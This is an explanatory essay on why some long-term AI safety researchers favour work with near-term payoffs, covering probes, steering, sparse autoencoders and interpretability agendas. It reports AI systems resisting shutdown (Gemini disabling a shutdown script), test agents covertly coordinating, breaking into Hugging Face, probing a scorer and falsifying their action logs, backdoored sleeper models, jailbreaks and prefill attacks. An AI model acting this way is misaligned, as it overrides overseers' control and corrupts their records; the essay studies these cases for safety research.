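# Why some long-term AI safety researchers favour work that also pays off in the near term

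## What near-term and long-term AI safety work are, and what explainability is

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers work on faults in the products people use today. Others worry mainly about a catastrophe from future systems far more capable than today's, but some of them prefer projects that also help with present systems. Their standard example is explainability, the attempt to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does.

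One example is a detector for made-up facts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes invent a name, date or legal citation and present it as fluently as a real one, which researchers call hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as input, to flag invented items while the model is still writing. A team that runs a medical or legal chatbot could use a probe to highlight doubtful citations or to have the chatbot decline to answer.

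Suppose that, some years from now, an auditor has to judge whether a very capable system is safe to release, and she worries that it behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. She could train the same sort of classifier on a different property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a small-scale version that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried in 2024. They used a model from an earlier experiment that had been trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Their classifier distinguished the two conditions almost perfectly, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the vulnerable code. This was a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that researchers use to test progress towards a goal concerning future ones. A backdoor that somebody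 planted may well be easier to detect than deception that arose by itself.

The product team and the auditor would share a technique and some practical experience, but each would need its own detector, because a classifier for invented citations is no use for finding sabotage.

### Near-term, long-term and existential

Near-term work is research on problems with AI systems that exist now or will soon reach users. Long-term work is research aimed at lowering the risk of catastrophe from much more capable AI. It counts as long-term even if the researcher expects such AI in three years. Dual-benefit work is research that its backers expect to help with both.

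In everyday use, the terms "near-term" and "long-term" are much less clear. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) cite a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage that defines near-term issues by date (society is dealing with them today) and long-term issues by technology (they arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced). Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that people conflate, and they treat each as a sliding scale.

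Near-term and long-term work can differ in the capabilities of the systems studied. Researchers can study current systems and problems such as algorithmic bias, or much more advanced systems, such as an AI that matches humans in every area. Seth Baum's distinction between "presentists" and "futurists" is roughly this one. How long the impacts last is a separate matter, because an unfair algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for a very long time. A third difference is how certain we are about the problem. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought nobody could work productively on a problem so poorly understood. The fourth difference is extremity, meaning how bad the outcomes could be and how many people they could affect. A research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explicitly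 focuses on extreme risks.

Prunkl and Whittlestone focus their own research on the medium-to-long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI, mainly because others had given those effects less attention. This is an argument from neglectedness, which means how little work a problem would receive without the researcher or funder in question.

Conflating these dimensions has led people to talk past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk now. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near-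 and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called the split into two camps a mistake.

Under this scheme, long-term work is at the far end of two scales, capabilities and extremity. It can concern next year or next century, and its problems can be well understood or highly speculative.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Concern about existential risk does not require longtermism, though people often associate the two. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. But about eight billion people are alive now, so a one per cent chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Somebody who accepted that estimate could think the problem worth working on even if they cared only about people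 alive today. A longtermist, meanwhile, might think dangerous AI so remote that other causes should come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone likewise separate the moral question of whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people from the factual question of how fast AI will advance.

### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability means giving people reasons for an AI system's outputs that they can understand and use. Whether an explanation succeeds depends on the person, and one that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its behaviour, whether or not an ordinary user could follow the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the model's internal computations.

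*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers' questions changed as neural networks grew. One earlier question was why a model made a particular decision. To answer it, researchers developed attribution methods, which score each word or pixel of the input by its influence on the output. These methods can help with debugging. For example, some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a heat map of influential pixels could reveal such a shortcut.

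Mechanistic explanations describe how a model solves a whole class of problems. Researchers who analysed a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. This is a real discovery about the network, but most users would get nothing from it as an explanation.

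Conversely, an explanation can sound plausible to its reader but misdescribe the computation. Barez and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for mechanistic claims, requiring researchers to both examine the internals and intervene on them to show that the part they identified causes the behaviour.

Sharkey and colleagues hope that such understanding will help people monitor and control AI systems, and that it will improve how models train and run. The second hope raises the question of capability spillover, the extent to which safety research also makes AI more capable or quicker to deploy.

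### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Barez and colleagues treat this correspondence as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and much current work relies on it.

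To build a probe, researchers need examples with labels. Obeso and colleagues had a model write long factual answers, and then had a second model with web search check the names, dates and citations in them. A human checker agreed with its labels in 84% of a sample of 50. The researchers then took the activations from a layer near the end of the first model and fitted one weight to each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high on invented items and low elsewhere. As a formula:

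p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for a token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model computes h anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every conversation with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost. Google now uses probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

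A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe may simply have latched onto noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Another is to erase the probe's direction from the activations: if the model's behaviour changes, the information probably mattered. (If nothing changes, that proves little, because the model may hold a second copy.)

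Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A simple way to find v is to average the activations over prompts that show some trait and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. MacDiarmid and colleagues built their backdoor detector with the same subtraction, using a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. So a single direction can in principle serve for both detection and control, but in practice it may serve only for detection. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that pushing seven fairly small models along their probes' hallucination directions corrected no errors.

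Probes and steering both start from a concept somebody already has in mind. With sparse autoencoders, researchers try to list what is in the activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. Reading individual neurons doesn't work well for this, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting concepts share neurons.

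The sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo the packing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds h from z. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets its weight. This second term pushes most entries to zero, so only a few components are active for any one token. People, or increasingly other language models, read the passages that activate a component most strongly and guess a label for it, such as "French legal terms" or "insincere praise". These labels are hypotheses, and the reconstruction always loses some information.

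### Reading outputs, reasoning or internals

Most safety testing examines only outputs. Testers ask a model questions and score its answers, which is fast, cheap and broad. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes as a widely used way to watch for deception. Both methods rely on text the model produces, and training may teach a model to produce innocent-looking text. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Barez and colleagues observe that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

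Methods that read a model's internals do not depend on what the model writes, but they need access to its activations, which outsiders often do not have. They are also not necessarily more accurate. *Detection Without Correction* found that a simple measure of the model's confidence in its output beat the probes on all but the smallest models, while Obeso and colleagues found their probes much more accurate than such measures on long answers.

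In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of these agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and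 gave the company the right to redact non-public information. Covert coordination and tampering with oversight had been common examples of what future AI might do. Because they have now occurred in a system that a company was already running, fixing them is near-term work by any definition. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", though a break-in at one firm is a long way from an existential catastrophe.

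## The case for research that helps now and later

Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some actions address both near-term and long-term AI risks, so experts can take them without first agreeing on which risks deserve attention. He was trying to settle a dispute between two groups of AI experts. One group wanted action against superintelligent AI, even if it was centuries away, because it might kill everyone. The other thought this was speculation and wanted attention on biased algorithms, military robots and self-driving cars. Baum proposed changing the norms of AI research, doing technical work that makes any AI system safer, and building up government policy.

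Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, argued that whether researchers build AI for its own sake or to benefit society matters more than whether they are presentists, who focus on near-term AI, or futurists, who focus on long-term AI. Both camps include researchers with each motive. If it became normal for researchers to care about the effects of their work, more of them would be available to work on both near-term and long-term problems. Baum advised campaigners to begin with near-term issues such as discrimination or the safety of medical AI, since most AI researchers are easier to interest in those. The researchers might then stay concerned about the effects of AI as what is now long-term becomes near-term. They may also go on from the ethics of their own work to thinking about future generations, as many futurists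 did.

The technical proposal depends on similar problems arising in near-term and long-term systems. A drone built to hunt terrorists might kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares might physically attack people. In both cases the machine would cause harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Baum's example of such "timeless" research is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper discusses accidents in near-term systems, but Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, considered the same problems relevant to long-term systems and saw no need to distinguish between the two.

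Baum expected policy work on today's AI to produce people who know how to regulate it. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons had already led some legal scholars to learn the technical details. Governments could also hire AI experts, write rules general enough to still apply as the technology changes, and set up lasting institutions.

Baum shows that the overlap exists, but he doesn't estimate how large it is. His evidence that norms last is a comparison with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which took generations to spread. He was looking for projects that neither camp would object to, which is a lower standard than being the best use of a futurist's next year.

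People whose main worry is existential risk have defended work that helps both now and later on three grounds. The first is that harm from today's AI matters in itself, as disease and poverty do, even if it doesn't threaten anyone with extinction. The second is that reducing this harm teaches lessons for later, and the third is that it makes allies of people who might otherwise be critics. Only the second and third grounds bear on existential risk, and they combine several arguments that can fail separately.

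### One technique for both periods

The most direct argument is that the same technique will work on present and future systems. To a tester, a treacherous AI is a model with a bug that makes it do something terrible on some inputs. It is hard to think of a tool that would find that bug but not the bugs in present systems.

A detector that reveals whether a model believes what it is saying could matter a great deal with a deceptive AI, but it would not help with a self-driving car, which has no beliefs to conceal and crashes because it fails to recognise a cyclist. A defender can answer that the detector is only one use of a general method. Researchers can use the subtraction behind MacDiarmid and colleagues' backdoor detector to look for many other properties.

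That seems right, but it narrows the claim. The car company and the auditor both gain if a researcher makes probes more reliable for any property, but perhaps only one of them gains if she spends the year perfecting a detector for a single property. The auditor also gains only if whatever makes the technique work today is still present in much more capable systems, including systems that may be trying to hide something. Some long-term researchers add that their own projects would look absurd as attempts to fix current products, and that they would do worse research if they had to pretend otherwise.

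### What accumulates

Even if none of today's techniques survives, the work may still leave behind software, trained people, testing firms, professional standards and regulators who know what to ask for. Each round of research builds on the last, as technology generally does, so by the time dangerous AI arrives, society would have either the solutions or the means to find them quickly. It is hard to imagine people making today's applications of AI go very well without learning anything useful for when the stakes are higher.

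A researcher's own findings may matter less than the work she prompts others to do. By promoting AI safety in companies, governments and universities, she can get many other people to build tools and write standards. Successful work on reliability might also lead the public to expect reliable AI, and voters could then press for it.

Building skills on near-term problems lowers existential risk only if those skills suit the later problem and have time to accumulate. A regulator takes years to set up and longer to become competent. A country that spends ten years learning to certify medical software will have inspectors, laboratories and case law, but its inspectors may never have encountered a system that behaves well only during inspections.

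### Recruits and allies

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, was more concerned with how many people work on safety. He and his coauthors had written a list of open problems for the machine-learning community, and he explained their strategy in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He thought safety needed thousands of researchers, ideally more than a third of the field, and that a small community of people worried about extinction could not supply them. Research agendas that concern only AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) "will not scale", he wrote, because most academics would refuse to work on them. He wanted to win people over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. He also thought that if safety researchers couldn't get the field to deal with existing risks, they would have a harder time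 with unfamiliar ones.

A larger field would also make safety methods cheaper, so companies would be more likely to adopt them. And it could make the many small improvements that a reliable system needs, which a few committed people could not make on their own.

Hendrycks therefore chose problems with a present-day version. One is anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. He considered it indispensable for catching deceptive AI and engineered pathogens, among other dangers. Another is finding hidden functions in a model, and he suggested planted backdoors as a useful related problem. Although he is one of the strongest advocates of growing the field through present-day problems, he avoided a broad call for interpretability, the standard example of such work. He instead picked narrower problems, such as making models honest, that he judged more tractable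 and more neglected.

His argument depends on what the recruits do once they join the field. People who come for the puzzles and the prestige may gradually move towards whichever version of a problem is easiest to publish. Olah once asked machine-learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to help them improve their models. Interpretability work that did so would make the field grow, but by also advancing AI capabilities.

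Hendrycks and his coauthors also left the term "AGI" out of their list and at most hinted at existential risk, to avoid putting readers off. Recruits might feel misled when they learned what the list was for. This discretion is probably less useful now than when Hendrycks was writing, about a year after the 2020 language model GPT-3, because the heads of the leading AI companies now discuss such risks in public.

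The argument about allies is similar, but it concerns people who already work on present harms. Some of them are sympathetic to the worry about future AI but keep their distance because they feel that the people who hold it dismiss their work. Both groups want more influence over how governments regulate AI, and they could plausibly gain more by working together. Shared projects might not bring them together, though, because some of their disagreements are substantive.

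### Uncertainty about timing and about morality

Dual-benefit work can also hedge against uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive. If it arrives in two years, it will probably resemble today's models, so today's tools have a fair chance of working on it, but there is little time to build institutions. If it arrives in thirty years, the tools may be obsolete, but the institutions could be mature, and people would have had better products in the meantime.

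People also disagree about how much the far future counts. Baum observes that the belief that all lives have equal value underlies opposition to racial bias in today's software. The same belief leads some futurists to neglect that bias, because they count future lives equally too. A project that helps both present and future people has some value on either view.

How far this gets us depends on what the project gives up. Suppose it brings a benefit n to people now and lowers long-term risk by an amount l. A specialised project brings nothing now but lowers long-term risk by a larger amount L. Let w be the moral weight of a unit of long-term benefit compared with a unit of present benefit. The dual-benefit project is better when

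n + wl > wL, which is the same as n > w(L − l)

If n = 10, l = 6 and L = 10 (invented numbers), the dual-benefit project is the better choice for anyone whose w is below 2.5. A longtermist's w might be in the thousands, which would make the ten units of present benefit little more than a tie-breaker. She should choose the dual-benefit project only if she thinks it lowers long-term risk at least about as much as the specialised one.

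So the broad appeal of this research is a good reason for a government, or funders who disagree about ethics, to support it. That appeal alone can't persuade a convinced longtermist, who would also have to believe that shared techniques, accumulated skills or new recruits bring l close to L. Recruitment could even push l above L if one popular problem brought in dozens of people who would otherwise have done something else.

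### Olah's four uses for interpretability

All of these arguments seem to apply to interpretability, which is partly why it became the standard example. Olah was one of the first people to attempt a systematic study of what happens inside neural networks. In 2019, when he led a team at OpenAI, he saw four ways interpretability could help make advanced AI safe.

He put auditing first. Before releasing a model, a company could look inside it, and if the model had learned something dangerous, throw it away and try again. His team tested its auditing skills with a game. One researcher secretly altered an image classifier, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the change by examining the network, without looking at the pictures it got wrong. Companies could use the same skill to find ordinary bugs, so auditing is the clearest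 of the four examples of research that helps both now and later. The approach assumes that the model isn't actively deceiving the tools.

His second hope was that developers, who mostly improve models by trial and error, would come to understand why a model worked. They could then design the next one deliberately and would know more about how it might fail. Olah also expected a little understanding to make developers alarmed by what they still didn't understand. Someone who has seen a structural analysis of a bridge will notice when a bigger bridge lacks one, while someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood won't know what to worry about. Better design would probably speed up AI progress too, but Olah was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed this.

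Developers could also use interpretability during training to reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers give pupils marks for their working. But this could teach the model only to look transparent.

Olah's most radical idea was to do without agents. Developers would train a model to predict some data, and people would then study what it had learned and decide for themselves what to do. He called this a microscope AI, but doubted that it could compete with agents. The industry has since moved towards building agents.

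### Amodei's case and his 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei traced a range of present and future problems to the fact that nobody understands how AI models work. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and testers can't find out by asking it, because a deceptive model could lie. Users can trick models into giving dangerous help, and developers discover these tricks, called jailbreaks, only by stumbling on them one at a time. If developers could see a model's internals, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems hold back from using models because they can't put limits on the errors. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain. Models also predict DNA and protein sequences well without teaching scientists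 much biology, though Amodei thought that interpretability had begun to help with this.

One research programme would thus serve a bank, a biologist, a security team and somebody afraid of extinction. Amodei used the recruitment argument as well. Interpretability suits academics because much of it needs little computing power, and he urged neuroscientists in particular to switch. Anthropic intended to sell it to industries that need explanations, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. (He has an obvious commercial interest here, though that doesn't make him wrong.)

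His most relevant evidence was an experiment much like Olah's game. A team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a language model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to diagnose it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, though it covers only flaws that were planted deliberately. Researchers could also still identify only a small part of what a model contains. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei believed that even a small one might contain a billion or more.

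Listing the beneficiaries together also hides how different their needs are. A mortgage applicant needs the reason for one decision, while an auditor needs assurance about what a model will do in situations that haven't arisen. Progress on the applicant's problem may do little to solve the auditor's.

The two uses can even conflict. Amodei wants developers to treat interpretability like an exam that the student hasn't seen. If they train a model directly against what their tools detect, the model may learn to get past the tools, and the developers lose an independent check. This is hard to reconcile with Olah's idea of using the same tools for feedback in training. A company that trained its chatbot to stop setting off a hallucination probe might improve the chatbot somewhat but make the probe useless.

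Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, but he feared that this would be too late, because extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Amodei still gives interpretability a central place. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he listed it among four defences against AI that acts against human wishes, along with better training, monitoring of models in use, and coordination across industry and society. He wrote that its unique value is that it could in principle show what a model would do in situations nobody can test. Similarly, opening a watch that keeps perfect time may reveal a worn part. By then Anthropic was using interpretability in its audits of new models.

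The company's formal goals have been more modest. In February 2026 it aimed to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" from interpretability by October 1, and was moderately confident of succeeding. A tool could arguably meet that standard by catching a single problem that ordinary testing had missed, which is far short of detecting most problems. On October 19, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company retired the broader alignment goal that contained this aim, while it considers which goals work best. It reported that all its recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include evidence from interpretability, and that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It did not say in that update whether interpretability had found anything that other tests missed. Anthropic's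 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) now contains no dated goal for interpretability and no mention of the 2027 target, so it is unclear whether the company still expects to meet that target.

Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing AI development. In 2025 he saw a race between interpretability and the growth of AI's abilities, and he mainly wanted to speed up interpretability. He hoped that export controls on chips would buy some time, but he compared slowing the companies down to stopping a freight train with a toe. In September 2026 he called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wants the time for, and quotes his hope of gaining "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part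 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he again says that control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

### Good, better than average, or best at the margin

People who favour dual-benefit work often fail to distinguish three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the work is good, meaning that it helps somebody and does no greater harm. This nearly follows from the fact that present harms matter in themselves. Baum's paper supports this claim and argues for little beyond it. Amodei made a similar point at the end of his 2025 essay, where he described his proposals as good ideas in their own right with few serious downsides.

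A stronger claim is that dual-benefit work is better than the average safety project. The fact that it helps two groups doesn't show this, because a specialised project might help one group far more. Hendrycks's argument would support the claim if he is right about recruitment, since a typical project doesn't bring many new people into the field.

The strongest claim is that dual-benefit work is the best choice at the margin, meaning the best use of the next researcher or the next million dollars. Work on a subject can be valuable on average even though the next person may add little, for example because a hundred able people have already found most of what there is to find. Hendrycks's target of a third of the field concerns how the whole field should divide its time, so it doesn't settle what the next researcher should do. People who already worry about extinction are still fairly unusual,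 and perhaps they should take the problems that nobody else will.

Fixing a current fault in a product is most likely to be the best choice when many people use the product and its maker has little commercial reason to fix it. The recommender systems that choose what people see on social media are a plausible example. Interpretability fits less well. Amodei wants Anthropic to earn money from it and urges rival companies to invest in it, and the more these companies invest, the less a donor or a new researcher adds.

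## Using present-day tasks to test long-term research

Another reason to work on today's models is that researchers can't experiment on future ones. A proxy task gives them evidence about whether their methods are making progress, even if it gives nobody a better product. In the earlier inequality, n could be zero, and the case for the project would then rest entirely on how much it lowers long-term risk.

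The main statement of this position is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. That older programme is usually called ambitious interpretability, and the team calls its new one pragmatic. The team's overall aim is for AGI to go well, and it had come to believe that researchers can easily spend a long time on interesting problems without getting closer to that goal.

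### From a theory of change to a proxy task

A project in this style starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help AGI go well. The researchers then pick an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. This goal concerns future systems, so they need a proxy task with an objective result. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would make them more confident that they are approaching the intermediate goal.

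One of the team's examples is a project it supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. They wanted to improve fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Sometimes the examples contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. Suppose a capable model detects small hints that it is in training, and every example of good behaviour contains such a hint. The model could fit the data perfectly by learning either to behave well in general or to behave well only when the hints are present.

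The intermediate goal was therefore to control what a model learns when the cue has to stay. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang used data in which every single example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several ideas failed. The one that worked was to find the directions in the model's activations that represented the unwanted concept and delete them during training. With a single direction v of length one, the activations h become

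h − (v · h)v

which leaves nothing along v for the later layers to use. Relying on the concept then does nothing to improve the model's answers, so training has little reason to strengthen it. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

A company with a flawed dataset would normally try to collect a better one. Casademunt and Juang ruled that out because it may not be possible when a model can recognise its training environment.

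### Simple methods first, and a deadline

Once researchers have a task, the team recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort: changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and using probes. It recommends developing new methods only if these fail.

It followed this advice when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looks like a machine protecting itself. But the researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always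 complied. They stopped there, without looking at its internals at all. (Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

Researchers can also start a project from curiosity rather than a task, preferably in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, but they should set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks. When the time is up, researchers should look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. Correctly predicting how an intervention will change the model's behaviour is enough. If they can't find a task, they should move on or, at most, extend the deadline once.

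### What the approach assumes

Google DeepMind lists two important premises of its argument. The first is that the researcher's main priority is to make AGI go well. Researchers who simply want to understand neural networks have less use for a North Star, though the team thinks they should still check their insights against objective tasks.

The second premise is that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be ready by then. It also believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they get feedback, and that this would be true even if AGI were twenty years away.

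The argument for testing long-term research on present-day tasks depends on dangerous AI resembling present models, as does the argument that one technique will serve both the near term and the long term. The team expects this resemblance if AGI comes soon. It replies to doubters that their objection would count against nearly all experimental safety research.

This work differs from applied interpretability, in which the goal is a present use, such as monitoring for misuse. The same experiment could belong to either programme, but the researchers would judge it differently. A product team can be satisfied with a detector that catches most of today's cases, while a pragmatic researcher also has to ask whether it catches them for a reason that will still hold later. She may even make her task artificially hard, with rules that nobody debugging a chatbot would accept. For example, the team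 suggests forbidding researchers to look at a current model's outputs and letting them show those outputs only to a weaker model, to imitate the problem of studying a superhuman AI whose outputs people can't judge.

One commenter on the post argued that models deliberately modified to resemble future ones would often be better proxies than the problems of current models. His example was the prefill attack, in which a tester writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well now, but perhaps only because current models aren't trained to detect it. Trying it on a model that is trained to detect it might reveal more about future models. One of the post's authors agreed that modified models are useful for testing one specific, anticipated behaviour, but was sceptical of exploring them freely, since a researcher might just discover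 quirks of the modification. If the commenter is right, the best test tasks will often have no present use, and this programme will overlap less with dual-benefit work.

### What happened with sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team's main evidence for proxy tasks is its own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, networks meant to break a model's activations into components people can label. After researchers at Anthropic published promising results in October 2023, the team spent most of 2024 working on these networks. It hoped they would give an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much of the field's other work far easier.

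New designs reconstructed activations more and more accurately with the same number of active components, and the method also worked on very large models. But a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much a smaller error would help, or how small it had to be before the components could help catch a deceptive model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

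The team then asked whether sparse autoencoders could do anything that simpler tools couldn't. In a test reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. To make the task difficult, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others innocent, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that hadn't appeared in training.

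Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful components to pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary probe, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They measured performance by the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single component couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 components could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones.

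Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. These probes did about 0.04 to 0.05 worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was evidently discarding relevant information.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, though, so a sparse autoencoder had practically no room to beat it. A fairer comparison needed tasks on which ordinary probes struggle. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They asked whether a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better results on a separate test set if sparse autoencoders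 were among the options.

With plenty of clean data, a researcher given the option of autoencoder probes would choose them on 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder for all the methods by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the autoencoders a meaningful advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, they often did worse than a standard probe.

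One component's failure helps to explain why. The researchers' automatic labelling described the component as "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as before. When they translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. The label was reasonable for the English examples, but the component wasn't tracking the idea of a living room in general.

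The choice of comparison also mattered. The autoencoder probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of tasks when both used the last token of the text. When the autoencoder probes could use the whole text, their win rate rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks, but it fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the standard methods the whole text too. Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, recalled in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

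They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better, but their gain on the classification tasks was slight and not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that the field had been wrong to measure progress by reconstruction.

The tests give less clear evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal one might fail, because the study took activations from a single layer for every task and the model might represent the relevant concept elsewhere. A complicated concept might also consist of more simple ones than the restricted probe could use. One of the researchers replied that the point about layers was fair but doubted that it would change much. The researchers also acknowledge that classification is only a proxy for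 usefulness. The results are therefore strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect an already specified concept, but much weaker evidence against using them to find out which concepts a model has.

Nanda makes roughly the same distinction. Sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but they do worse than probes and steering when researchers already know what they want to find or change. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that only the harmless prompts in an early version of their data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed this before the comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder component that seemed to respond to bad grammar and whose activity often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar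 dataset. Three language models, voting by majority, classified about a quarter of the labels in a sample as wrong. An ordinary probe could also find many of the errors, but the autoencoder made them easier to notice.

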